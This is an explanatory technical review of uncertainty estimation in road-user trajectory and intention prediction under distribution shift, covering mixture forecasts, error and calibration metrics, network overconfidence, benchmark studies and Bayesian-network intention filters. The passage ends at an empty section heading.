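# Estimating uncertainty in the prediction of road users' trajectories and intentions under distribution shift

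## What a road-agent predictor does and what its uncertainty means

Trajectory prediction, also called motion forecasting, is the part of an automated vehicle's software that estimates where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds. It sits between perception, which finds and tracks cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and planning, which chooses the vehicle's own path. The road users it forecasts are called road agents, and the model that makes the forecasts is called a predictor. Nobody can be sure what another driver will do, so a useful predictor returns several possible futures with a probability for each, and planning depends on those probabilities being right. Most predictors today are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. When the traffic a vehicle encounters differs from the recordings, which is called distribution shift, the predictor's errors usually grow, and its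 probabilities may no longer match how often its forecasts are right.

### Inputs and outputs

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of more than 100,000 twenty-second traffic scenes from six American cities, sets a typical prediction task (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021, *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*). The predictor receives one second of each agent's positions, headings and velocities, a map with lanes, crosswalks and stop signs, and the state of the traffic signals. It returns the agent's trajectory, its sequence of positions, for the next eight seconds. Entrants to the benchmark submit six trajectories per agent, each with a likelihood (*MotionLM*, 2023). Other widely used datasets include Argoverse 2, with five seconds of past motion and six of future motion; nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore; and INTERACTION, which concentrates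 on busy intersections and roundabouts (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*).

Suppose a car drives up the stem of a T-junction, where recordings show half the cars turning left and half turning right. The simplest predictor outputs a single path. If it is a network trained to minimise squared error, it will return the average of the two turns, which runs straight ahead off the road. A predictor can instead output a Gaussian for each time step, which gives a most likely position and an ellipse of spread around it. This represents some uncertainty, but a single ellipse must be very wide to cover both turns, and its peak still lies between them, where no car goes.

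A weighted mixture solves this. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving*, give the position y at each time step the density

p(y) = w₁ · N(y; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_K · N(y; μ_K, Σ_K)

Each of the K terms is one mode, a distinct possible future. N is the Gaussian density, μ is the mode's mean position, and Σ is the spread around it. The mode's probability, or weight, is w, and the weights add up to one. At the junction, two modes with weight 0.5 each are enough. Many predictors leave out the spread and return only the paths and their weights. Generative models instead draw one trajectory at a time, and the fraction of draws that turn left, say 48 in 100, gives the probability of a left turn.

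An intention predictor gives probabilities for a fixed list of manoeuvres, here "turns left" and "turns right", without predicting the path itself. *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats an intention as the deliberate aim behind an action. The intention precedes the action, so predicting it correctly gives the planner earlier warning. However, the available labels are coarse. Most of the 17 datasets the paper compares record only whether a pedestrian will cross, and the vehicle datasets mostly record lane changes.

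Any of these forms can describe one agent at a time (a marginal forecast) or several together (a joint forecast). If another car approaches along the main road, the first car may be likely to pull out now and the other may be likely to drive on at full speed. The two cannot safely happen together, but a pair of marginal forecasts cannot represent that. On pairs of interacting vehicles, Ettinger and colleagues cut the eight-second error of a simple network from 4.16 to 3.81 metres by training it to forecast both vehicles jointly.

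### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The even chance of left or right is aleatoric uncertainty, which exists because the future itself is open. *Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2024) uses the same junction as its illustration. Ten thousand more recordings would make the 50% estimate more exact, but the next car's turn would be just as hard to predict. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A predictor trained in cities without trams might encounter a T-junction with a tram line across it, and the probabilities it gives there would not be based on any data about how drivers behave around trams.

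Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a probability of 0.5 in both cases, but only the word's meaning can be looked up. Similarly, a predictor with thorough information about a junction and a predictor with none may both return 0.5. A planner can't tell the two apart from a single output, so it has to compare several plausible models.

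Shao and colleagues further divide aleatoric uncertainty into short-term and long-term parts. Measurement noise and small variations in steering produce a tight, short-term scatter, which the ellipses describe. The choice among manoeuvres produces a long-term uncertainty with several peaks, which the modes and their weights describe.

The aleatoric share of the total uncertainty depends on the predictor's inputs. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the result of observing only some of the factors behind a driver's decision. In the INTERACTION data, they traced high values mainly to varied driving styles and to not knowing which way a driver meant to go. An indicator light supplies some of that missing information. Once the predictor receives the light's state, the even chance might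 become 95 to 5 for a car that signals left, although nothing about the driver has changed.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman and *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, both observe that adding a feature tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit. The predictor at the junction must now learn about hazard lights and about drivers who signal late or forget to cancel. The choice of model also matters, because a richer model can find structure in what another treats as irreducible noise, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes. The baselines of Ettinger and colleagues give an idea of the effect of adding inputs. For vehicles, the average error of the best of six forecasts fell from 2.63 metres with past motion alone to 1.34 metres when the network also received the map, the traffic signals and features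 for the interactions between agents.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data can remove, fails if the additional data is more of the same. In the proof, every training case comes from one region, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to a hidden bit. In a second region, the label equals that bit, so a single observation from there reveals it, but no amount of data from the training region does.

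Similarly, a predictor could learn about trams from a modest set of recordings made in a city that has them, but not from a million more scenes from cities without them. Young also works out what happens when a small share of the training data is relevant. The number of scenes needed grows in inverse proportion to that share, so a situation that occurs once in 100,000 scenes requires roughly 100,000 scenes before the uncertainty falls much. The problem is milder in real traffic than in the construction, because junctions with trams still have lanes, kerbs and drivers who brake, as other junctions do. Even so, the source of the data can matter more than the amount.

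### Kinds of distribution shift

In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) name three kinds of shift in driving: spatial, such as a vehicle in an unexpected place; behavioural, such as erratic movement or a traffic violation; and environmental, such as new weather or an unseen road layout. Rarer agent types and degraded sensing also belong on the list.

A new city is a familiar example of distribution shift. *UniTraj* (2024), a framework for training the same predictors on several datasets, found that one of them, AutoBot, had higher error in cities where it had not trained. Predictors trained on the Waymo data generalized best to other datasets, followed by those trained on Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes. *UniTraj* attributes this order to the size and variety of the Waymo data. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a planning model trained only in Las Vegas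 did worst in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. But moving to another country does not always cause a serious shift. *Beyond Features* (2025) compared predictors trained around Stuttgart and in Sunnyvale, California. On the Sunnyvale test, the Stuttgart predictor did better than the local one, which had a smaller and less varied training set.

A difference in prediction error between datasets can also have several causes at once. *HetroD* (2026), a set of drone recordings of mixed traffic, reports larger errors in scenes with denser and more varied agents. It also reports that predictors trained on drone footage transfer to other drone datasets better than predictors trained on data from car-mounted sensors, because the view from above leaves few gaps in the tracks. Some of the error that seems to come from a change of city is therefore due to a change of sensor. Agent types are also unevenly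 represented within a dataset. In the Waymo data, 57% of scenes contain a pedestrian and only 16% contain a cyclist.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, avoid the mixture by staying inside one dataset. They took about 45,000 Waymo scenes, held back some 15% that were unusual in one chosen respect, and trained five predictors on the rest. The error at the end of the best forecast trajectory then rose, on average over the five, as follows:

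| Scenes held back for testing | Rise in final error |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 0.6% |
| Unusual road layouts | 13.0% |
| Many irrelevant agents, which the test then deletes | 21.1% |
| High safety relevance | 10.9% |

The unusual layouts were mostly plain, straight corridors, simpler than the city streets in the training part. A minimal predictor with no map did slightly better on them, while all four predictors that used the map did worse. An unfamiliar scene is therefore not necessarily harder to predict. Distance error rose less in the safety-relevant scenes than under the other two shifts, but the share of forecasts that passed within 25 centimetres of another agent's real path rose by about 26%.

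Distelzweig and colleagues imitated faulty sensing by reversing or shuffling the target vehicle's recorded history, blanking half of every vehicle's history, or deleting three quarters of the lanes from the map. Prediction error rose overall. These corruptions are crude and easier to recognise than a slightly misplaced lane or a track that jumps from one cyclist to another.

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that in image classification, a category missing from the training data is a clear sign of shift. A trajectory predictor, however, returns coordinates for any input, so its output may not show that a shift has occurred.

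Most of these examples change the inputs. If x is what the predictor receives and y is what the agent then does, a covariate shift changes p(x), the mix of scenes, but not p(y|x), the way agents act in a given scene. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines a concept shift as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives an example from traffic signal control, in which identical vehicle counts at an intersection lead to very different traffic over the following minutes.

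If roadworks close the left arm of the T-junction and the map does not show it, cars approach exactly as before, but all of them turn right. The predictor still gives each turn a probability of 50%. No check on the inputs can find the problem, because the inputs are ordinary; it can be detected only from the outcomes. If someone adds the closure to the map, the input becomes unfamiliar, so the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and changed outcomes also depends on what information the predictor receives. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the extreme case, in which somebody may swap their example coin between tosses and even estimating the uncertainty becomes difficult, perhaps impossible.

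### Measuring error and uncertainty

If a forecast of three future positions misses the true ones by 0.5, 1 and 3 metres, its average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of these distances, 1.5 metres, and its final displacement error (FDE) is the last of them, 3 metres. When a predictor returns several trajectories, benchmarks usually score only the best, and the errors are called minADE and minFDE. For example, if a car turns left, the left-turn forecast has the errors above, and the right-turn forecast is off by 12 metres on average, then minADE is 1.5 metres and minFDE is 3 metres. In some papers the best trajectory is the one with the smallest average error, and in others it is the one whose endpoint is nearest the true one.

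That calculation does not use the stated probabilities. A predictor that gave the left turn 50% and one that gave it 1% both score 1.5 metres if their paths are the same. Extra guesses also never worsen the score. When Ettinger and colleagues let their best baseline return more trajectories, minADE kept improving. Their alternative, mean average precision, penalises confident forecasts that turn out false. It peaked at three trajectories for horizons of three and five seconds, and at six for eight seconds.

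Brier-FDE, which Navarro and colleagues and *UniTraj* report, partly fixes this. It adds (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the probability of the best trajectory. The 3-metre error scores 3.25 for the predictor that gave the left turn 50% and 3.98 for the one that gave it 1%. The penalty never exceeds 1, so errors of several metres still make up most of the score.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) has no such ceiling. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, or of the probability density where the outcome is a position. For the turn alone, a stated 50% costs 0.69 and a stated 1% costs 4.61. For a position along the road, take a Gaussian forecast whose centre is 3 metres off:

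| Stated standard deviation | NLL |
|---|---|
| 1 metre | 5.4 |
| 3 metres | 2.5 |
| 10 metres | 3.3 |

Negative log-likelihood is lowest when the predicted spread matches the error, so a forecast scores worse if it is too narrow or too wide. Scores can be negative because a density can exceed 1, and they are comparable only on the same data in the same units. They also depend on which version of the formula a paper uses. The version in Shi and colleagues scores only the spread around the best trajectory, so it leaves out the mode weights, as minADE does.

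Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups forecasts by stated probability, measures the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose that 60 of 100 forecasts have a stated probability of 90%, and 45 of them (75%) come true. The other 40 have a stated probability of 60%, and 24 of them (60%) come true. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points. For predicted regions, the corresponding check is coverage, which means that 90% regions should contain the true position in about 90% of cases. A predictor can be well calibrated but uninformative. One that gives a 50% probability of a left turn at every T-junction has an ECE of zero if half of all cars turn left, even if it ignores every indicator light.

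AUROC measures how well a score, such as the predictor's epistemic uncertainty, detects shifted scenes. It is the probability that the score is higher for a random shifted scene than for a random familiar one. If two shifted scenes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar ones score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the shifted scene has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten would not change it, and a high AUROC is no evidence that the uncertainty has the right size. Results on driving data can be far below 100%. On Shifts, a dataset whose test part contains cities and weather absent from its training part, De Vita and colleagues reached 71.0%, and the best earlier method in their comparison reached 56.8%.

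## Why a single trained network is overconfident outside its training data

A forecast is overconfident when its probabilities are too high, or its spread too small, for the errors that follow. A single network trained on recorded traffic may be only slightly overconfident on new recordings from the same streets but very overconfident at a junction unlike any of them. The causes include the training loss, the kind of function a network computes, and the fact that training produces only one of the many networks that would have fitted the recordings equally well.

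### The average path and its fixed spread

At the T-junction, a network trained on squared error forecasts a path between the two turns, and more training will not cure it. Suppose that after three seconds half the cars are 10 metres to the left and half are 10 metres to the right. A forecast at sideways position a has an expected squared error of

½(a − 10)² + ½(a + 10)² = a² + 100

which is smallest at a = 0, where no car goes. Forecasting a real left turn would double the error, from 100 to 200 square metres. The straight path is the correct solution for this loss, so more recordings would only bring the network closer to it.

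The network outputs only a position, but its loss implies an uncertainty. *Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020), a paper on reinforcement learning, notes that minimising squared error amounts to fitting a Gaussian whose mean is the network's output and whose variance is the same for every input. The best-fitting variance is the average squared error on the training data. If that is 4 square metres, the implied standard deviation is 2 metres on an empty straight road, at the T-junction and at a junction with a tram line. That is probably too wide for the straight road and far too narrow for the T-junction. It also stays at 2 metres when the traffic changes and the errors grow.

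### A variance learned from training errors

The obvious repair is to give the network a second output, a variance σ² that depends on the input, and to train both outputs on the negative log-likelihood. Leaving out a constant, the loss for one case with forecast μ and true position y is

½ [ log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ² ]

The logarithm term lowers the loss when the variance is small, and the other term raises it when errors are large relative to the variance. Over many similar scenes, the loss is lowest when the variance is near the average squared error, which is useful to a planner on familiar streets. *Selective Dyna-style Planning* suggests a further possible benefit, that a network too small to fit some part of the data can lower its loss by predicting a larger variance there.

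Large networks have the opposite problem, which Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, trace to the gradient of this loss. The gradient with respect to the variance is (σ² − r²) / 2σ⁴, where r is the error y − μ. A network with enough capacity can fit every training point exactly, noise included, so r goes to zero and the gradient becomes 1 / 2σ². Because this is always positive, each training step lowers the variance, and does so faster as the variance shrinks. In their experiments on molecules, photographs of faces and tabular data, networks trained this way often ended with variances near zero, and their test likelihoods were extremely poor until the researchers rescaled the variances on held-out data. Although the variances were wrong in scale, their ranking often survived, so cases with a larger predicted variance still tended to have larger errors.

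Rare situations are the most prone to overconfidence. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, point out that one observation is enough to estimate a mean but not a variance. If a training scene has no close neighbours, the network can fit its trajectory exactly, leaving no residual from which to learn a variance. A dataset can thus be large enough for a network to learn where cars go but contain too few examples of some situations for it to learn how much their paths vary.

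Detlefsen and colleagues trained a mean and a variance network on points from a wavy curve between 0 and 10, with noise that increased along the curve. Within that range, the mean fitted the curve almost perfectly, but the variance was too small. Beyond the range, the mean was badly wrong, and the variance did not rise. The loss does not penalize this, because it is a sum over training cases, all of which lie between 0 and 10. The variance at 15, for example, depends on weights chosen to fit that interval, so it would rise only by chance. The standard network also severely underestimated the spread in more than 130 years of daily temperatures, which give a good estimate of the true spread for each day.

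Jordahn and colleagues suggest another reason why the variance may not react. A network's deeper layers tend to keep whatever helps the forecast in training and compress the rest. If tram tracks never affected the forecast in training, a junction with tracks and one without may get nearly the same internal features, and therefore nearly the same variance. A classifier's confidence is more limited, at least near the boundary between two classes. Its probability is 50% on the boundary, so if its score is smooth, its confidence must stay moderate nearby. For instance, if the score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the confidence one unit from the boundary cannot exceed 73%. A Gaussian forecast has no such limit, because a separate output sets its variance, and a smooth mean does not constrain that output.

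### Class scores far from the data

The protection near the boundary does not extend to inputs far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of classifiers approaches complete certainty there. A ReLU is a unit that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A network built from these units is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

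The proof follows an input x outward along the ray αx, with α growing. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that last region, the score of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k holds the slopes for that class and a_k is a constant. One class has the steepest score along the ray, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities through their exponentials, gives the leading class

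1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes)

With two classes, a lead of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. The confidence approaches 100% as the lead grows.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, and Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this. It holds for almost every direction, except where there are exact ties, and assumes that inputs can grow without bound. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to soften probabilities, only moves the overconfidence farther from the data. Halving a lead of 10 still leaves a confidence of 99.3%, and going twice as far out restores the original lead. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, units respond only near stored points, so the probabilities become almost equal far from the data.

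Pixel values have fixed limits, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images, but Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on unfamiliar images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, had a mean confidence of 94.9% on its own test images. Its mean confidence was still 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, where every possible answer is wrong, and 82.5% on blurred random noise. Confidence fell further in a network trained on handwritten digits, from 99.1% on digits to 65.4% on pictures of clothing and 46.3% on noise. Confidence on the unfamiliar images stayed well above the 10% that complete ignorance among ten classes would justify. When the researchers multiplied noise images by increasingly large constants, the digit network reached 99.9% confidence at a median factor of 1.5 and the CIFAR-10 network at 8.1.

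How much of this carries over to trajectory prediction depends on the predictor. Many predictors compute their mode probabilities with a softmax, so the theorem covers them if everything before the softmax is piecewise linear. The proof does not cover transformers, which many recent predictors use, because their attention layers contain softmax functions of their own. The theorem also describes the limit of infinite distance from the training data, whereas a tram line puts a junction only a finite distance away. It therefore gives no estimate of the confidence at any particular junction, but it does show that an ordinary ReLU network does not automatically become less certain with distance. The same geometry affects a variance output, because the network computes it from a number that also changes linearly far from the training data and can fall as easily as rise.

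### One set of weights among many

Suppose two networks, trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights, agree to within centimetres on familiar streets. At the junction with the tram line, one forecasts that the car will stop before the tracks, and the other that it will drive on and end up 8 metres further along. Nothing in the recordings favours either forecast. If the two positions are equally plausible, their standard deviation is 4 metres, even if each network outputs a standard deviation of only 0.5 metres.

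Training keeps a single setting of the network's weights, along with an error estimate, such as 0.5 metres, learned from that network's own residuals. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) point out in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* that a Gaussian output captures the noise in the data but not the uncertainty about the network's parameters. Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles are meant to account for this parameter uncertainty by averaging over several settings of the weights.

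Leaving it out is expensive. If the car ends up 4 metres from the forecast, the full negative log-likelihood for a stated standard deviation of 0.5 metres is

½ log(2π) + log 0.5 + 4² / (2 × 0.5²) = 0.92 − 0.69 + 32 = 32.2

Almost all of it comes from the last term, which measures the squared error in units of the stated variance. A stated 4 metres would have cost 2.8. The wider forecast has its own price on familiar streets, where the typical error is 0.5 metres:

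| Stated standard deviation | NLL when the error is 0.5 metres | NLL when the error is 4 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres | 0.7 | 32.2 |
| 4 metres | 2.3 | 2.8 |

If a predictor had to use the same spread in every scene, the wide forecast would score better only if more than about 5% of scenes had the 4-metre error. At 1%, the narrow forecast has an average loss of 1.0 and the wide one 2.3. A benchmark drawn from the same streets as the training data can therefore give the best score to the predictor that fails worst elsewhere. Ideally the spread would widen only in unfamiliar scenes, but a single network gets no training signal for that.

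### Calibration under shift in image models

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) provided early general evidence by comparing an ordinary network with several ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising clicks. For the image tests, the researchers trained networks on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a median expected calibration error of 12.7 percentage points over the distorted sets, and a quarter of the sets had an error above 28.8 points. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the figures were 10.2 and 16.4 points.

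Accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortions became stronger, whichever method the researchers used. Good calibration on familiar images usually did not carry over to distorted ones. Enlarging the network by doubling the number of filters, the units that detect visual patterns, improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium and strong distortion.

Gustafsson and colleagues tested networks that predict numbers, a task closer to forecasting a position than classification is. They adjusted the networks' 90% intervals on held-out familiar images until coverage, the share of true values inside the intervals, was exactly 90%. One task was to count the cells in a microscope image. When the test images resembled the training images, coverage was very close to 90% for all five basic methods they compared. When the networks were trained only on images with 50 to 150 cells and tested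 on images with 1 to 200, coverage fell sharply for all five. Even for an average of five Gaussian networks, a well-regarded method, it was about 59%. Coverage fell a little further with each step that widened the gap between the training and test ranges.

Real shifts reduced coverage less in some cases and about as much in others. Coverage was between 82% and 89% on satellite images from African countries absent from the training set. It was between 60% and 80% for estimates of the volume of the heart's left chamber, when training used contracted hearts and testing used full ones. None of the five methods reached 90% coverage on any of the six real-world datasets.

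Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent image classifiers with extensive pretraining were underconfident rather than overconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate on ImageNet than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a larger calibration error (9.4 points versus 3.8). On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the recent models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

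Distribution shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in every architecture Hekler and colleagues tested, though by less in the recent ones. The recent models had started out too cautious, so this rise brought most of them closer to calibration. Rescaling confidence on familiar data removed that initial caution, and under the strongest distortions one recent model ended up worse calibrated than before the correction. Rescaling also did not help in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of models for satellite images, where one model's calibration error under heavy cloud was 40.0 points before rescaling and 40.3 after.

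Hekler and colleagues found a different ranking of architectures on four medical image datasets than on ImageNet, so large-scale pretraining may not make trajectory predictors cautious in the same way.

### Predictors on altered roads

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, say that trajectory predictors often fail silently under shift, with forecasts that still look plausible on the map while their accuracy collapses and the reported uncertainty does not rise. They cite earlier work for the claim about uncertainty. In their own comparison, a detector that scores each moment separately using negative log-likelihood had an AUROC of 71% on highway data, 64% in mixed city traffic and 58% in dense, unstructured traffic. It did better than chance in all three settings, but by the smallest margin in the most complicated traffic.

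The loss of accuracy is easier to document. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) took scenes from the first Argoverse dataset, recorded in Pittsburgh and Miami, and bent the road ahead of the vehicle into a single turn, two opposite turns or a series of ripples. They shifted the vehicles sideways with the lanes. They also slowed the recorded car if it would have exceeded the highest speed at which tyre friction can hold a car on the new curve, about 12 metres per second for a radius of 20 metres. For each scene, they then searched for the alteration that drove the forecast furthest off the road.

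On the original roads, the three predictors that Bahari and colleagues tested produced a forecast with at least one off-road point in 1% to 2% of scenes. On the worst altered roads, they did so in 63% to 82% of scenes. A simple rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane stayed at 0%, so the altered roads were drivable. The altered-road figures are worst cases by design, and gentler bends caused fewer failures. The predictor LaneGCN failed in 8% of scenes at the mildest setting and 66% at the full one. Bahari and colleagues also searched public maps for similar places and found real streets in New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico where LaneGCN forecast off-road paths.

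Their tentative explanation is that in most training scenes a car's past motion shows where it is going, so a network can do well while making little use of the map. If so, two settings of the weights would fit the recordings about equally well, one that mostly extends the past motion and one that follows the lanes. A follow-up experiment is consistent with this explanation. After further training on altered scenes, LaneGCN left the road in 46% of the worst cases instead of 66%. Its errors on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 metres on average and 2.98 metres at the end, so testing only on those scenes would not have distinguished the two versions.

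How a predictor represents the road also matters. In *Stay on Track* (2023), predictors that received positions measured along and across the lane handled the altered roads, while those using x and y coordinates failed. In lane coordinates, a sharp bend looks much like a straight road, so the altered scene is less unfamiliar. The remaining errors came mostly from choosing the wrong lane as the reference, for example just behind a fork.

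Bahari and colleagues scored LaneGCN on the path it ranked most probable, and that path left the road in 66% of the worst cases. They did not measure uncertainty.

### Stated probabilities in ControlledShifts

The *ControlledShifts* experiments of Navarro and colleagues, which held back unusual Waymo scenes for testing, provide some evidence about the predicted probabilities. They found unusual road layouts by turning each map into a graph, grouping similar graphs and holding back the groups that differed most clearly from the rest. They used a risk score to select safety-relevant scenes. For the third shift, they deleted agents that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the automated vehicle, which ideally should not change the forecast.

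Four of the five predictors were transformers, with between 1.5 and 27.2 million parameters, and the fifth was a naive network that receives only past motion. Excluding the naive network raises the average increase in minFDE from 21% to 23% for irrelevant agents, from 11% to 13% for safety relevance and from 13% to 17% for road layouts. Among the transformers, AutoBot's error rose by 37% on the unusual layouts, while Wayformer's and MTR's rose by about 8%.

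Since Brier-FDE is minFDE plus the penalty (1 − p)², subtracting one published average from the other recovers the average penalty, first on familiar scenes and then on the held-back ones:

| Predictor | Random split | Irrelevant agents | Safety relevance | Road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 0.694 → 0.695 | 0.694 → 0.694 | 0.694 → 0.695 | 0.695 → 0.694 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.472 → 0.463 | 0.453 → 0.570 | 0.466 → 0.490 | 0.458 → 0.504 |
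| Wayformer | 0.486 → 0.479 | 0.475 → 0.542 | 0.479 → 0.491 | 0.483 → 0.518 |
| MTR | 0.523 → 0.518 | 0.516 → 0.625 | 0.519 → 0.510 | 0.529 → 0.559 |

AutoBot's probabilities apparently did not rank its trajectories at all in these experiments. Its penalty is the same everywhere, including on familiar scenes, and equals (1 − 1/6)², the value for six trajectories with equal probabilities. So although the penalty barely changes on the new layouts while the error rises by 37%, this is not evidence of confidence that ignores a shift.

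The penalty does change for the other three predictors. Removing the irrelevant agents raises SceneTransformer's penalty by as much as if the probability of its best trajectory had dropped from about 33% to 25%, and MTR's by as much as if it had dropped from 28% to 21%. The changes are smaller on the new layouts and smaller still on the safety-relevant scenes, although the final errors of these three predictors rise by 8% to 11% on those scenes. Navarro and colleagues trained each predictor only once per split, and the penalty changes by up to 0.009 even when the split is random, so the smallest changes may be due to chance.

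The penalty may be higher because the predictor spread its probability more evenly over the six trajectories, which would be a sensible response to an unfamiliar scene, or because it put more probability on a wrong one. The published averages do not distinguish between these cases. They also concern only the ranking of the modes, not the width of the forecast. If a predictor's errors double, its Brier-FDE is the same whether its ellipses stay half a metre wide or double in width too.

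## Predicting intentions with Bayesian networks, filters and classifiers

A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first. Each node has a table or formula for its probabilities given the values of the nodes that point to it. A person can read every step of the calculation, which is hard to do with a large neural predictor because it computes its probabilities from millions of weights. If it gives a left turn 50%, it is hard to find out why it didn't give 80%. Bayesian networks differ from Bayesian neural networks, which are neural networks with a probability distribution over their weights.

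### A graph of conditional probabilities

Take a car on a motorway whose driver will keep to the lane, change left or change right. This manoeuvre, m, is hidden, because no sensor measures it. Sensors do measure the car's speed, its sideways offset from the lane centre, the gap to the car ahead and the state of the indicator. In the simplest graph, an arrow runs from the manoeuvre to each of these four observations. The probability of any combination is then a product:

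P(m, speed, offset, gap, indicator) = P(m) · P(speed | m) · P(offset | m) · P(gap | m) · P(indicator | m)

The graph has no arrow between the offset and the indicator, which represents the assumption that, once the manoeuvre is known, the offset gives no further information about the indicator. Such assumptions keep the model small. If each of the five variables has three possible values, a table of all combinations needs 242 probabilities, while the product needs only 26. An engineer can check each of these 26, for example the share of drivers who signal before changing lanes to the left.

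A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the graph at every time step, with an added arrow from the manoeuvre at one step to the manoeuvre at the next. Recursive Bayesian filtering computes the probability of the hidden manoeuvre step by step as observations o arrive:

P(m_t | o_1 … o_t) = (1 / Z_t) · P(o_t | m_t) · Σ P(m_t | m_(t−1)) · P(m_(t−1) | o_1 … o_(t−1))

The sum over the possible manoeuvres at the previous step is the prediction, made before the new observation arrives. Multiplying it by P(o_t | m_t) is the update, and Z_t is the constant that makes the results add up to one.

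Suppose a car approaches a stop line and the current probability that its driver intends to stop is 80%. If an intention persists from one step to the next with a probability of 90%, the predicted probability at the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The next measurement shows that the car has not slowed down, which is four times as likely if the driver intends to drive on as if the driver intends to stop. The update multiplies the probability of each intention by the relative likelihood of the measurement, so the probability that the driver intends to stop falls to (0.74 × 1) / (0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × 4) = 42%. The next cycle starts from this value.

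### Intentions at intersections

The 90% comes from an early application to driving, *Evaluating Risk at Road Intersections by Detecting Conflicting Intentions* (Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán, 2012). Their dynamic Bayesian network has three hidden variables for each vehicle's behaviour: the manoeuvre, the distance to the stopping point, and whether the driver intends to stop. The observations are position, heading, speed and turn signal, which the test cars sent each other by radio. A map supplies a typical path for every permitted manoeuvre. A position near a manoeuvre's typical path is evidence for that manoeuvre, and a speed that fits the usual way of braking for the stopping point is evidence that the driver intends to stop.

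A fourth hidden variable represents whether the driver should stop, given the priority rules and the gaps between vehicles with right of way. The method defines risk as the probability that a driver should stop but does not intend to, so it needs no trajectory forecast. Lefèvre and colleagues computed this probability with a particle filter, which tracks many randomly drawn hypotheses and weights each by how well it fits the observations.

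The system recognised the danger at least half a second before impact in all 320 simulated collisions. On average, it did so about a second earlier when a driver ran the stop line than when a driver stopped and then pulled out in front of someone, because the approach speed already indicated that the driver would not stop. Automatically braking the offending car would have prevented 88% of the collisions in which the driver ran the stop line and 98% of those in which the driver stopped first. Warning the other driver would have prevented only 21% and 3%, respectively.

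The warning came early enough in all 90 test runs with real cars. But the drivers were expecting it, and those with priority were told to stay below 40 kilometres per hour. The researchers set the alarm threshold to the lowest value that caused no false alarms on the test data, so the results don't show how often false alarms would occur elsewhere.

### Counting one signal several times

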